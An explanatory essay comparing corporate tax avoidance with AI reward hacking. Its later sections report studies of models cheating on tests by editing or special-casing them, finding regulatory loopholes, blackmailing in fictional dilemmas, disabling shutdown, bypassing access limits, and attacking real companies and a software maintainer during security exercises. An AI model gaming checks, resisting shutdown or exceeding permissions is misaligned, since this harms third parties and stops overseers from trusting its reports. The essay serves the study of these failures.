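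Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, used tax returns from 1998 to 2011 to find more than 1.2 million cases in which a company could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in only 37 percent of these cases, collecting $187 billion of the $357 billion available. Over much of the same period, other companies were enlarging their losses to get the same kind of refund.

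One reply is that even an owner who cares only about money should let some refunds go, because claiming one means reworking old tax returns. Zwick's cost-benefit test partly supports this reply. For losses made between 1998 and 2002, he used companies' actual profits over the next ten years to compare carrying the loss back for a refund with waiting to deduct it from later profits. The carryback was worth more in 79 percent of cases, and waiting made sense in the rest. He also estimates that filing a claim cost most small and medium-sized companies between $40 and $3,000. Half of the available refunds were below about $5,700, so the fee would have used up much of some of them.

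But companies also passed up refunds far larger than the fee. Small and medium-sized companies left about half of the refunds above $10,000 unclaimed, and larger companies left about a quarter of those above $100,000. Many don't seem to have made a decision at all. Of the companies that didn't claim, only 30 percent had ticked the box on their return to give up the carryback, and 38 percent hadn't added the loss to their record of unused losses the following year.

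The test leaves out some costs that are hard to measure, such as the fear that a claim will lead to an audit. These may matter most for the largest companies. Among refunds worth more than waiting, the smallest tenth of companies left 65 percent unclaimed and companies around the 90th percentile of size left only 25 percent, but the largest left 43 percent. If filing fees were the main obstacle, the unclaimed share should have kept falling with size. Large companies that paid the alternative minimum tax, which can reduce the value of a refund, were about 20 percentage points less likely to claim. Others may have wanted to avoid complicating an audit already under way. Zwick calls this evidence suggestive. If these costs did deter large companies, many of their decisions were reasonable.

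### What the tax preparer changes

In 2011, 96 percent of American corporations paid an outside preparer to file their income tax return. Zwick compared 62,431 companies before and after they changed preparers. Using a certified public accountant rather than an unlicensed preparer raised the chance of a claim by 6.8 percentage points. Preparers with larger clients also claimed more often.

A company may hire a better tax preparer because it has just hired a better manager, who would have claimed the refund anyway. Zwick therefore looked separately at 4,912 companies that changed preparers when the old one died or moved at least 75 miles away. A preparer's death is unlikely to coincide with a change in the client's management. Zwick used the larger sample to predict how much each change of preparer should alter the chance of a claim. If new managers had caused the earlier result, the prediction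 should have failed for these companies, but claims changed by about 94 percent of the predicted amount.

These companies still chose their new preparers, and a well-run company may choose better. As a further check, Zwick used only the part of the change he could predict from the old preparer's characteristics. A company that loses an unusually weak preparer will usually get a better one, even if it picks at random. The estimates ranged from 73 to 115 percent of the predicted effect, with wide margins of error. Together, these results are good evidence that preparers influence what small companies claim. He found no clear effect among the largest tenth of companies.

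Owners could sensibly have decided not to shop around for a better preparer, because the expected gain was small. For a typical refund of about $7,000, Zwick's figures imply that claiming it was worth roughly $1,900 more than waiting, after the fee. Replacing a preparer near the bottom of the range with one near the top raised the chance of a claim by only about 13.5 percentage points, so the better preparer was worth about $250 each time the company was eligible. The average company in the data was eligible only twice in fourteen years.

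The preparer's interests may also differ from the owner's. US rules generally forbid preparers to charge a share of the refund, so they bill by the hour or by the form. A preparer who overlooks a $50,000 refund loses only a few hours' fees. Some preparers claim refunds less often than others, and Zwick can't tell whether they know less about the law, worry more about audits or avoid the work. If they lack knowledge, everyone involved may still want the client to pay less tax, but if they avoid the work, the company is paying more tax because its preparer wants to save effort.

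### Why don't firms use more shelters?

A tax shelter is an arrangement that a company enters mainly to reduce its tax. Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?* quotes David Weisbach of the University of Chicago, who wondered, given the variety of shelters available, "why any business pays tax at all." Researchers use the term "undersheltering puzzle" for the question of why companies don't use shelters more. In one year, at least 60 of the Fortune 500 paid no US income tax on combined profits of $79 billion. But tax rates among S&P 500 companies from 2007 to 2012 ranged from 1 percent to more than 60 percent and averaged 29 percent, according to figures cited by Christensen (2015). *The Asymmetric Tax Consequences of Foreign Tax Haven Use* calls it a puzzle that some firms don't do more tax planning when its known risks are fairly low.

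A company's tax rate alone doesn't prove that it is neglecting its taxes or using shelters. A drug company that does a lot of research, for example, may pay a lower rate because it earns tax credits that a supermarket can't. Shelters also have drawbacks beyond the adviser's fee. Research described by the University of Iowa found that firms with a wider choice of investments used shelters less, because they could earn more by putting their money elsewhere. Financially unstable firms also used them less, since a shelter saves little if there is no profit to shelter. According to the American Accounting Association's *CEOs are at risk not only if their firms pay a lot* (2017), chief executives are at risk when their firms pay either much more or much less tax than similar firms.

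Another explanation is that managers can use tax shelters to divert money from shareholders, since shelters often move money through structures that outsiders find hard to follow. Paying managers in shares gives them a reason to cut the company's tax, but it also makes diverting money less attractive, which gives them less reason to use shelters. In American data, increases in incentive pay have tended to go with less sheltering, so the second effect may be stronger. However, researchers can't observe most shelters directly. They infer them from the gap between the profits a company reports to shareholders and to the tax authority, which can have other causes.

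Incentive pay also probably explains little of the variation between companies. In *Explaining Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Andrew Belnap, Kaitlyn Kroeger and Jacob Thornock compared 31 proposed explanations using two decades of data on listed American companies. According to the McCombs School of Business' summary, *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?*, what a company invests in accounts for 34 percent of the differences in cash tax rates, while the structure of the chief executive's pay and the makeup of the board explain relatively little.

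### Executives who change companies

If low taxes were a fixed goal of the company, replacing an executive should have little effect on its tax avoidance. Scott Dyreng, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew tested this by studying executives who had worked at more than one company, which let them separate an executive's influence from the company's. They summarized the work for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2010). They argue that top executives are partly responsible for the differences in tax avoidance between firms. An executive may have this effect just by setting the "tone at the top," without working on the tax return.

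The effect of individual managers looks large in later data. McCombs School of Business reports that lasting differences between managers account for 24 percent of the variation in tax rates in a study by Belnap, Kroeger and Thornock.

That figure may be too high. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting Managerial "Style"*, tried to replicate a well-known 2003 study that used the same general method to measure managers' influence on decisions such as debt and research spending. When they assigned managers' periods of employment to firms at random, which should have removed any influence, the results were generally about as strong as before. Because the method estimates a separate effect for every manager, often from only a few years of data, chance differences can easily look like a manager's influence. Their study wasn't about taxes, but the tax estimates could have the same weakness.

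Even a real effect wouldn't show that executives want different things, because some may just be better at the job. *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance* finds that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of managerial ability is associated with a 3.15 percent reduction in the cash tax rate over one year. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a model to show how small differences in expertise can grow. In a complex business, managers give their limited attention to what they already know best. So a chief executive who knows a little more about tax might spend much more time on it and end up with a much lower tax bill than a colleague with the same goals who knows more about marketing.

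Advisers differ too, but in bigger companies they seem to matter less than the people inside. Using confidential tax data, Belnap, Hoopes and Wilde (2024), in *Who really matters in corporate tax?*, found that top executives and company accountants explained more of the variation in tax outcomes than outside preparers and the accounting firms that employ them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Partner Matters More Than Firm on Business Taxes* (2023) reports that the data covered more than 94,000 returns from businesses with at least $10 million in assets, and that finance and accounting chiefs had the greatest impact. The partner at the accounting firm had twice as much impact on a client's cash tax rate as the firm itself. Zwick's results probably differ because his companies were smaller. Half of them had assets below $500,000, and a company that small may have no finance chief.

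Owners don't always ask their tax staff to save as much cash as possible. Armstrong, Blouin and Larcker (2012) found that tax directors with more incentive pay worked at companies that reported a lower tax expense to shareholders, but their incentive pay had little relation to the tax those companies paid in cash. Under accounting rules, a company generally has to report postponed tax as an expense today, so a tax director whose bonus depends on the reported expense has little to gain from postponing tax. This could also help explain why some large companies don't claim refunds for their losses. If a company expects to use a loss later, it can often report the same tax expense whether it takes the refund now or waits.

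### Paying tax on profits that never existed

Some firms that invent profits also pay tax on them. Merle Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew studied 27 American firms that corrected their accounts after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, accused them of fraud between 1996 and 2002. Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* reports that these firms had paid about $320 million in tax on roughly $3.36 billion of false profit. On average, a firm paid 11 cents in tax for each dollar it had made up. Material Sciences, one of the 27, overstated its 1996 profit by $5.6 million and paid almost $2.2 million in tax on that amount.

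One firm faked sales by shipping empty boxes to an invented customer at an employee's address and invoicing that customer. If it had reported these sales to shareholders but not to the tax authority, it would have had to explain the difference in its accounts and on a schedule attached to its tax return. An analyst might then have asked about the difference. Paying tax on the fake sales made the profit look ordinary and gave the tax authority no reason to investigate, because the firm was paying more than it owed.

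These firms still cared about tax. They paid an average of 11 cents in tax per dollar of false profit when the top federal rate was 35 percent, which suggests that many of them avoided the full tax. They may have used up old losses or kept part of the false profit off their tax returns. The tax authority might also refund the tax if the fraud came to light. But they chose a higher reported profit over a lower tax bill, which a firm devoted to low taxes would not do.

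The study covers only firms that corrected their accounts after the regulator accused them, so it can't show how common this behavior is. Honest companies face a milder version of the same choice, because a deduction that lowers taxable income may also lower the profit that shareholders see. According to Lester and Olbert, one of the main contributions of accounting research is documenting that companies' real responses to taxes vary with their financial reporting incentives.

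### One objective or several?

All of this behavior could serve a single goal, making the firm's owners richer. On this view, a firm pays tax it could avoid when the fees, the attention required or the loss of investor confidence would outweigh the tax saved. This explains most of the unclaimed refunds at small companies well. These companies claim refunds more often when the refunds are larger and when their tax preparer is likely to know the rules, as one would expect if attention and knowledge were scarce.

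Paying tax on invented profits makes more sense as a way to serve the managers' goals than those of the firm or its shareholders. The people who gained were mainly managers and the shareholders who sold while the price was high. Most of the companies collapsed after the investigation. Shareholders who kept their shares had borne the tax on profits that didn't exist, and then lost much of their investment. The chief executive was among the accused at most of the firms, and the finance chief at about half.

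The executive effects and the missing shelters could reflect either what people know or what they want. To tell which, a researcher would have to change one without changing the other.

| Change | If everyone wants lower taxes but attention is limited | If people want different things |
|---|---|---|
| Tell some preparers, and the owners of other companies, about a refund | Both messages raise claims | The message to owners works much better |
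| Base the tax director's bonus on cash tax instead of reported tax expense | Little changes | The company postpones more tax and claims more refunds |
| Send a finance chief to a new company with equally skilled staff and advisers | The tax rate there hardly moves | The tax rate moves toward the one at the old company |

The first experiment would be the easiest to run. Zwick suggests training preparers or having the system calculate refunds automatically. Preparers told him that their tax software didn't fully automate the claim. Congress abolished the carryback in its 2017 reform, but many other countries still offer one. The message to owners would have to include a simple way to claim, because otherwise an owner might ignore it just for lack of time.

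A company may keep finding new tax schemes because its finance chief or an outside accountant is determined to lower its taxes. If the company stops looking when the finance chief leaves, the goal was probably the finance chief's rather than the company's.

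## Do AI systems change their work or only their scores?

AI systems do both. Developers train many of them to earn high scores, and a system can raise its score by doing the task better or by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. In recent tests, the share of apparent successes that came from exploits ranged from almost none to more than a third. Training a model to behave well raises the same problem, because its behavior can improve in the developers' tests but nowhere else.

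### How training on a score works

A language model generates text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The scores can come from people or from a program, which may be a model trained to predict people's ratings. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model produces more attempts like the ones that scored well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search for the behavior that earns the most reward.

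Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives early examples. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down. In a boat-racing game, a system that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course kept circling to hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

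Training can lead a model to raise its score without doing the task, even if neither the model nor its developers planned to cheat. Suppose a model tries 100 times to write a program. Five attempts work, and ten just contain a list of the answers that the tests expect. All fifteen pass and earn the same reward, so training makes both kinds more common, and the fake ones were already twice as common as the real ones.

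### From tax returns to test scores

Bengio and colleagues compare reward hacking with tax avoidance. A corporation's reward is profit, and lawmakers intend it to seek profit within the law, but it may look for loopholes, for example by hiring a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally. They also compare a corporation's attempts to influence the law with reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that rewards it.

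| For a firm | For an AI system | Example: repairing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The work done on the task | The program runs correctly |
| Tax return | The score | The number of tests passed |
| Real response | Doing the task better | The model fixes the fault |
| Relabeling or false statement | Reward hacking | The model writes the expected answers into the program |
| Second measurement | A held-out audit, meaning a check that played no part in training | Someone runs tests that the model never saw |

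The comparison between relabeling and reward hacking is imperfect. A furniture maker that relabels its dinners still makes furniture, but a model that copies the expected answers into a program hasn't done the job at all. Reward hacking can also involve a real action of the wrong kind, as when the robot arm moved the block, much like a firm cutting pollution only on monitored days.

Firms and models can also come to use loopholes in different ways. Somebody at a firm usually knows the rule and chooses the scheme, but training can reinforce an exploit that a model found by accident. Such a model is more like a bookkeeper who always uses the heading the software suggests.

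### How much of a score is real?

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports how often 22 models passed 23 computer-hacking exercises and how often they did so without cheating. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. The models cheated in 37 percent of their passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most passes, with 19, and achieved 8 of them without cheating.

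The corrected figure probably understates what the models can do, because a model that cheated on an exercise might have solved it honestly if it had found no shortcut. This matters a lot when cheating is common. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the high figure counts cheating as success. Excluding those attempts would have removed some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the numbers reliable.

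Other tests show very little effect. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, fourteen models made 2,912 attempts, and penalizing cheating changed only eight of their scores. Models tried to cheat in other attempts too, but those had already scored zero. The low figure therefore shows that cheating rarely raised a score, but it undercounts how often models tried to cheat.

It is also hard to say where gaming begins. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) counts answers to science questions that a model reached by a shortcut, such as guessing the formula, instead of deriving them. The share was 2.2 percent on easy questions and 37.4 percent on the hardest. Difficulty may not explain the whole increase, because the easy questions went to a group of leading models and the hard ones to a group that included weaker models, which used shortcuts more. Presenting a guess as a derivation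 is somewhat like relabeling an expense, though grading only the final answer encourages it.

### Tests that contradict the task

All of these figures depend on someone's judgment about which successes were honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of that judgment by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, the test requires two incompatible answers at once. They told the models to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model that passed had almost certainly disobeyed.

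The models could read and edit the tests, and they got several tries. On tasks based on repairs to large, real programs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54 percent of those whose tests contained incompatible answers. On shorter programming puzzles whose tests contained one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9 percent.

Some models edited the test, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognized the test and treated it differently, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. When one test required the same error code to equal two different words, GPT-5 created a kind of object that counts as equal to any word.

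Small changes in the setup had large effects:

- On puzzles with incompatible answers, GPT-5 gamed more than 85 percent of the tests when the instructions only told it to write the function and leave the tests alone. Telling it to stop and report faulty tests cut this to 1 percent. The same change cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 only to 33 percent.
- On the larger programs, stricter instructions helped much less, cutting GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent.
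- Giving models a way to hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate on those programs from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- Hiding the tests cut successful gaming to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

The first and third results suggest that GPT-5 was often trying to do the task as it understood it. If it had been trying to pass by any means, an easy way to give up shouldn't have made so much difference. The 54 percent result is harder to excuse, because those instructions plainly prohibited shaping the code to fit a faulty test.

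Zhong and colleagues also let models read the tests but not change them, which blocked one way of cheating. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It worked less well on models that cheated in several ways, because they could still write code to fit the tests. As with firms, the models that kept cheating may simply have had more options.

### Do newer models cheat less?

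Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that a contradictory test can look broken, so a model may repair it openly and in good faith. Their tasks look possible and make clear that the model should work alone, but each contains a clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the model must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file mentions another file that contains the coordinates. The model is counted as cheating if it tries to open the second file, but not if it only notices the clue.

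Across ten kinds of task, the average rate ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were at 46 and 47 percent. On a matched set of tasks, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than several newer ones. The two older models found fewer of the clues and used a smaller share of those they found.

An average like this combines very different rates. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on every office assignment but on only 2 percent of board games. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate rose from 42 to 97 percent when Phan and colleagues ran it in a general-purpose program instead of its maker's own. GPT-5 gamed three quarters of one set of programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but never looked for the existing solution in *CheatBench*'s programming tasks. A cheating rate describes a model in a particular setting, much as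 an elasticity of taxable income describes firms under a particular tax code.

Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the model's own work could reduce cheating substantially, but not reliably. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. Claude Opus 5 once wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step, so a model's stated reasoning can be a poor guide to what it will do.

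*Why do models task game* (2026) reports that models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that doesn't exist. This is weak evidence that some cheating comes from a general habit of bluffing. The two could also go together because some developers take less care to prevent either.

### Loopholes in simulated laws

In the tests above, the models exploited a program's checks or a planted shortcut. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to tax law. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, and trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to score well in them.

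Thirty-two of the systems come from real regulations, such as rules on insider trading or drug patents, in which people once found loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the fixes and checked whether the model would find the old loopholes. Twenty more contain invented loopholes, and the last twenty put the same invented loopholes in imaginary worlds.

In each round, the model reads the rules and the scoring method, then writes six plans. It is not told to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the results and awards points. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds it to the rules for the next round. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. A permitted plan earns 0.5 points, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank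 among the six.

In an airline example, the model earned points for reaching its destination cheaply. It proposed "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler books a longer trip that connects at their real destination and skips the last flight. It also advised against linking a frequent flyer account or checking a bag, which the airline would send on to the final stop. That single plan matched nine of the ten fixes actually made or proposed for such rules.

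Over ten rounds, the trained model recovered 61.25 percent of the historical fixes, and 90.85 percent of the loopholes it found matched at least one of those fixes. Liu and colleagues compared the model with three ways of searching for loopholes without training, each with the same limit of 60 plans.

| Method | Historical fixes recovered | Found loopholes that match a fix | Invented loopholes recovered | Imaginary-world loopholes recovered |
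|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Write plans in rounds and show the patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combine and vary the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training helped with the real regulations, but the untrained model could recover more than half of the fixes if it wrote enough plans. For the other two groups, the best search without training did at least as well as training. Liu and colleagues explain that real rules have many interacting loopholes, which leaves more for training to discover, while each invented rule has only one weak spot.

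Memory may explain some of the historical result, because the loopholes are public and the model had probably read about many of them. In the drug-patent case, the model's early plans led to patches resembling reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and its later plans led to patches that Congress has debated but not passed. Either insight into the rules or having read the debate could explain this pattern.

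### Can the simulation be trusted?

The model may have learned to get favorable responses from Gemini-3-flash rather than to exploit the rules. Gemini-3-flash both ran the simulation and judged whether each loophole matched a historical fix. But the historical fixes come from an outside record, so the evaluation does not depend entirely on Gemini-3-flash.

Liu and colleagues checked three parts of the process:

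- On 100 pairs of loopholes and fixes, Gemini-3-flash agreed with the human verdict 93 times. The two people who first judged each pair had agreed with each other on only 83.
- People accepted its reading of the actions in a plan in 89.8 percent of their judgments.
- They showed the model being trained two plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

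Liu and colleagues take the last result as evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the simulator's tendency to favor certain plans. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because training can favor plans that do well in a simulator even if the model can't pick them out in advance. The robot arm didn't need to understand its scoring rule either. None of the checks shows that a plan would work against a real airline or tax office, so Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism and make no claim about real economic damage.

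Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the model's first successful loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. A penalty has no effect on a plan that never triggers it, and many of these plans, like legal tax avoidance, were designed to stay within the rules.

### Does finding new loopholes show a goal?

If a firm switches to a new tax scheme after the old one closes, that is fairly good evidence that it is pursuing a goal. SocioHack closes one loophole after another, and the AI being trained keeps finding new ones. In five of the rule systems, the researchers extended training to 100 rounds, and the AI found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each.

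This shows that the reinforcement learning process keeps producing new ways to score when someone blocks the old ones, but it is much weaker evidence about the model itself. The training program changes the weights after every round, giving no reward for a blocked plan and extra reward for a record score. Under those conditions, new methods would emerge even if the model had no lasting aim, as long as its plans varied enough for some to get through. The training program is like an accountant who sends clients a new tax scheme whenever an old one is closed.

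The second row of the table comes closer to testing the model by itself, because the model's weights stayed fixed while it was shown its loopholes being closed. It recovered 42.81 percent of the fixes, fewer than when it wrote all its plans at once without seeing any patches. So there is little sign that the untrained model was good at replacing a blocked method.

The count also makes many of the later discoveries look newer than they were, because later plans often kept the same trick and reworded it to fit the patches. The best scores mostly came early, and by the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems.

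There is better evidence that training had a lasting effect. A model trained only on the historical rules did better on the invented and imaginary ones than a model trained on those directly, by more than 15 percentage points at its best. The researchers picked the best of several saved versions, which inflates the result somewhat. Still, the model seems to have learned a general skill. The result doesn't show that it also learned an objective, because it was still instructed to get a high score in the new systems. To test for an objective, researchers could give the trained model, with its weights fixed, a task in which a loophole is available but earns nothing.

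Asking models about loopholes also doesn't establish whether they change their work or only their scores. They often refused when told directly to hack a system, but hardly ever refused when asked to get a high score in it. When asked to review loopholes found during training, they flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

### Training for good behavior

Developers also train models to behave well and use tests to judge the result. In 2025, Anthropic found that models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train such behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests that covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

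| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but its answers discuss its values and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

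The last two rows look equally good on these tests alone. As a second measurement, Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained to give advice did best in the audits' overall misbehavior category, although its training was much less like the tests and used less than a twentieth as much text.

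The quality of the reasoning in the advice mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate on the tests was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

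A released model showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways.

The narrow improvement was not relabeling, because the model did behave better in the tests, just as the air was cleaner on monitoring days. But it would be a mistake to assume the same improvement in other situations. The results also don't imply that the model was recognizing the tests and changing its behavior for them, as Volkswagen's software did, because a model that had learned only what to do in one kind of dilemma would produce the same results.

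Training on the test can also make the score useless for finding problems, because the score no longer reflects the model's behavior. French officials would recognize this problem from the firms that declared 49 employees, where the reported number was no longer a reliable guide to the real one. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky when the test stands for a much broader failure, but sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

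However, training a model to correct a measured fault can also improve its results on other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve results on several public benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't used and in longer audits. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, but the study wasn't designed to compare this approach with using only one.

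This kind of success seems far from automatic. Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He says that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from inside one company, not a measured rate, but it fits the results from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

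Lindsey is also concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful as a check. His team wants to monitor a model's internal activity directly. That could provide a second measurement that is harder for the model to influence, like the social security records in France. Developers would have to avoid training the model to make those readings look good, or the model would learn to game them too.

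## When does evasive behavior by an AI system show a lasting goal?

Evasive behavior is good evidence of a lasting goal if it serves the same end in many different tasks and continues when that end no longer helps with the task at hand. Few known cases come close to meeting both conditions. In the most serious incidents of 2026, AI models attacked real people and organizations during security tests. The evidence suggests the models were mainly trying to finish an assigned exercise and reasoned badly about whether their targets were real.

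### Four explanations for one workaround

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases involving Claude models. Claude sometimes bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and sometimes bypassed limits on its own web-reading tool. Mostly, it worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

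Suppose a user asks a model to collect some prices, and the model gets into a paid page without paying. The model may have a lasting goal, such as gaining as much access as it can, that it would pursue during any task. It may only be trying to finish this task, in which case it would stop seeking access if the user canceled the request. It may have misunderstood, for example by mistaking the payment screen for an error. Or training may have left it with a habit of trying another way in whenever a page fails to load. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to change the situation, for example by canceling the request, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

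| Change | Lasting goal of gaining access | Drive to finish the task | Misunderstanding | Narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that paid pages are off limits | Stops only if it expects to be caught | May stop, or find an excuse to continue | Stops | May carry on, because the page still fails to load |
| The site closes that way in | Tries another | Tries another | Tries another if it still thinks it has permission | Repeats itself or gives up |
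| The user accepts an incomplete list | Still tries to get in | Stops | Stops | Does the same at the next failed page |
| The next task doesn't need paid pages | Still tries to get in | Ignores them | Ignores them | Does the same if one fails to load |

Blocking one way in shows whether the behavior is a habit, but not whether it comes from a lasting goal or a drive to finish the task. The last two changes distinguish those two better. More than one explanation can also apply at once, since a model with a strong drive to finish may misread unclear evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

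### What clearer instructions change

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models math problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the cause was conflicting instructions, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

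A model with a strong goal of staying on would have had just as much reason to resist after the clarification. This model might still have a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides, but its behavior can be explained without one.

Clearer instructions also helped in one of the 2026 incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. Each began as a practice exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

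Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company and attacked it. The researchers replayed the incident from points in the record, changing one detail at a time. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company in 69 percent of replays. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice that the company didn't permit access cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A message from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

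This fits a misunderstanding about permission. When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real, but also that it had authorization. The misunderstanding was careless, though, because the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of replays.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. It published harmful software in a public software library while insisting that the internet around it was a simulation. Researchers replayed the incident, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to this plan. The share of replays in which it said the internet was real, or might be, rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the signs. It stopped publishing there only when told outright that the site was live on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated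 place to do the same thing.

### Facts and orders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, during a security exercise in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Models took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

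Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident in a simulation. A model on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of them in place, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person. With all 16 in place, it still continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

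Mythos 5 therefore responded far more to an order than to facts that should have made the order unnecessary. This is poor evidence that the model had a goal of attacking people, since a model with that goal should have disobeyed the order more often. It is better evidence that the model gave little weight to harm when avoiding it would have interfered with the task. The three exceptions are still worrying, although a summary is an unusual place for an instruction, and the model might have been more likely to follow one from the user.

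Anthropic found that a user's reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun it, which would explain some of this persistence without any goal.

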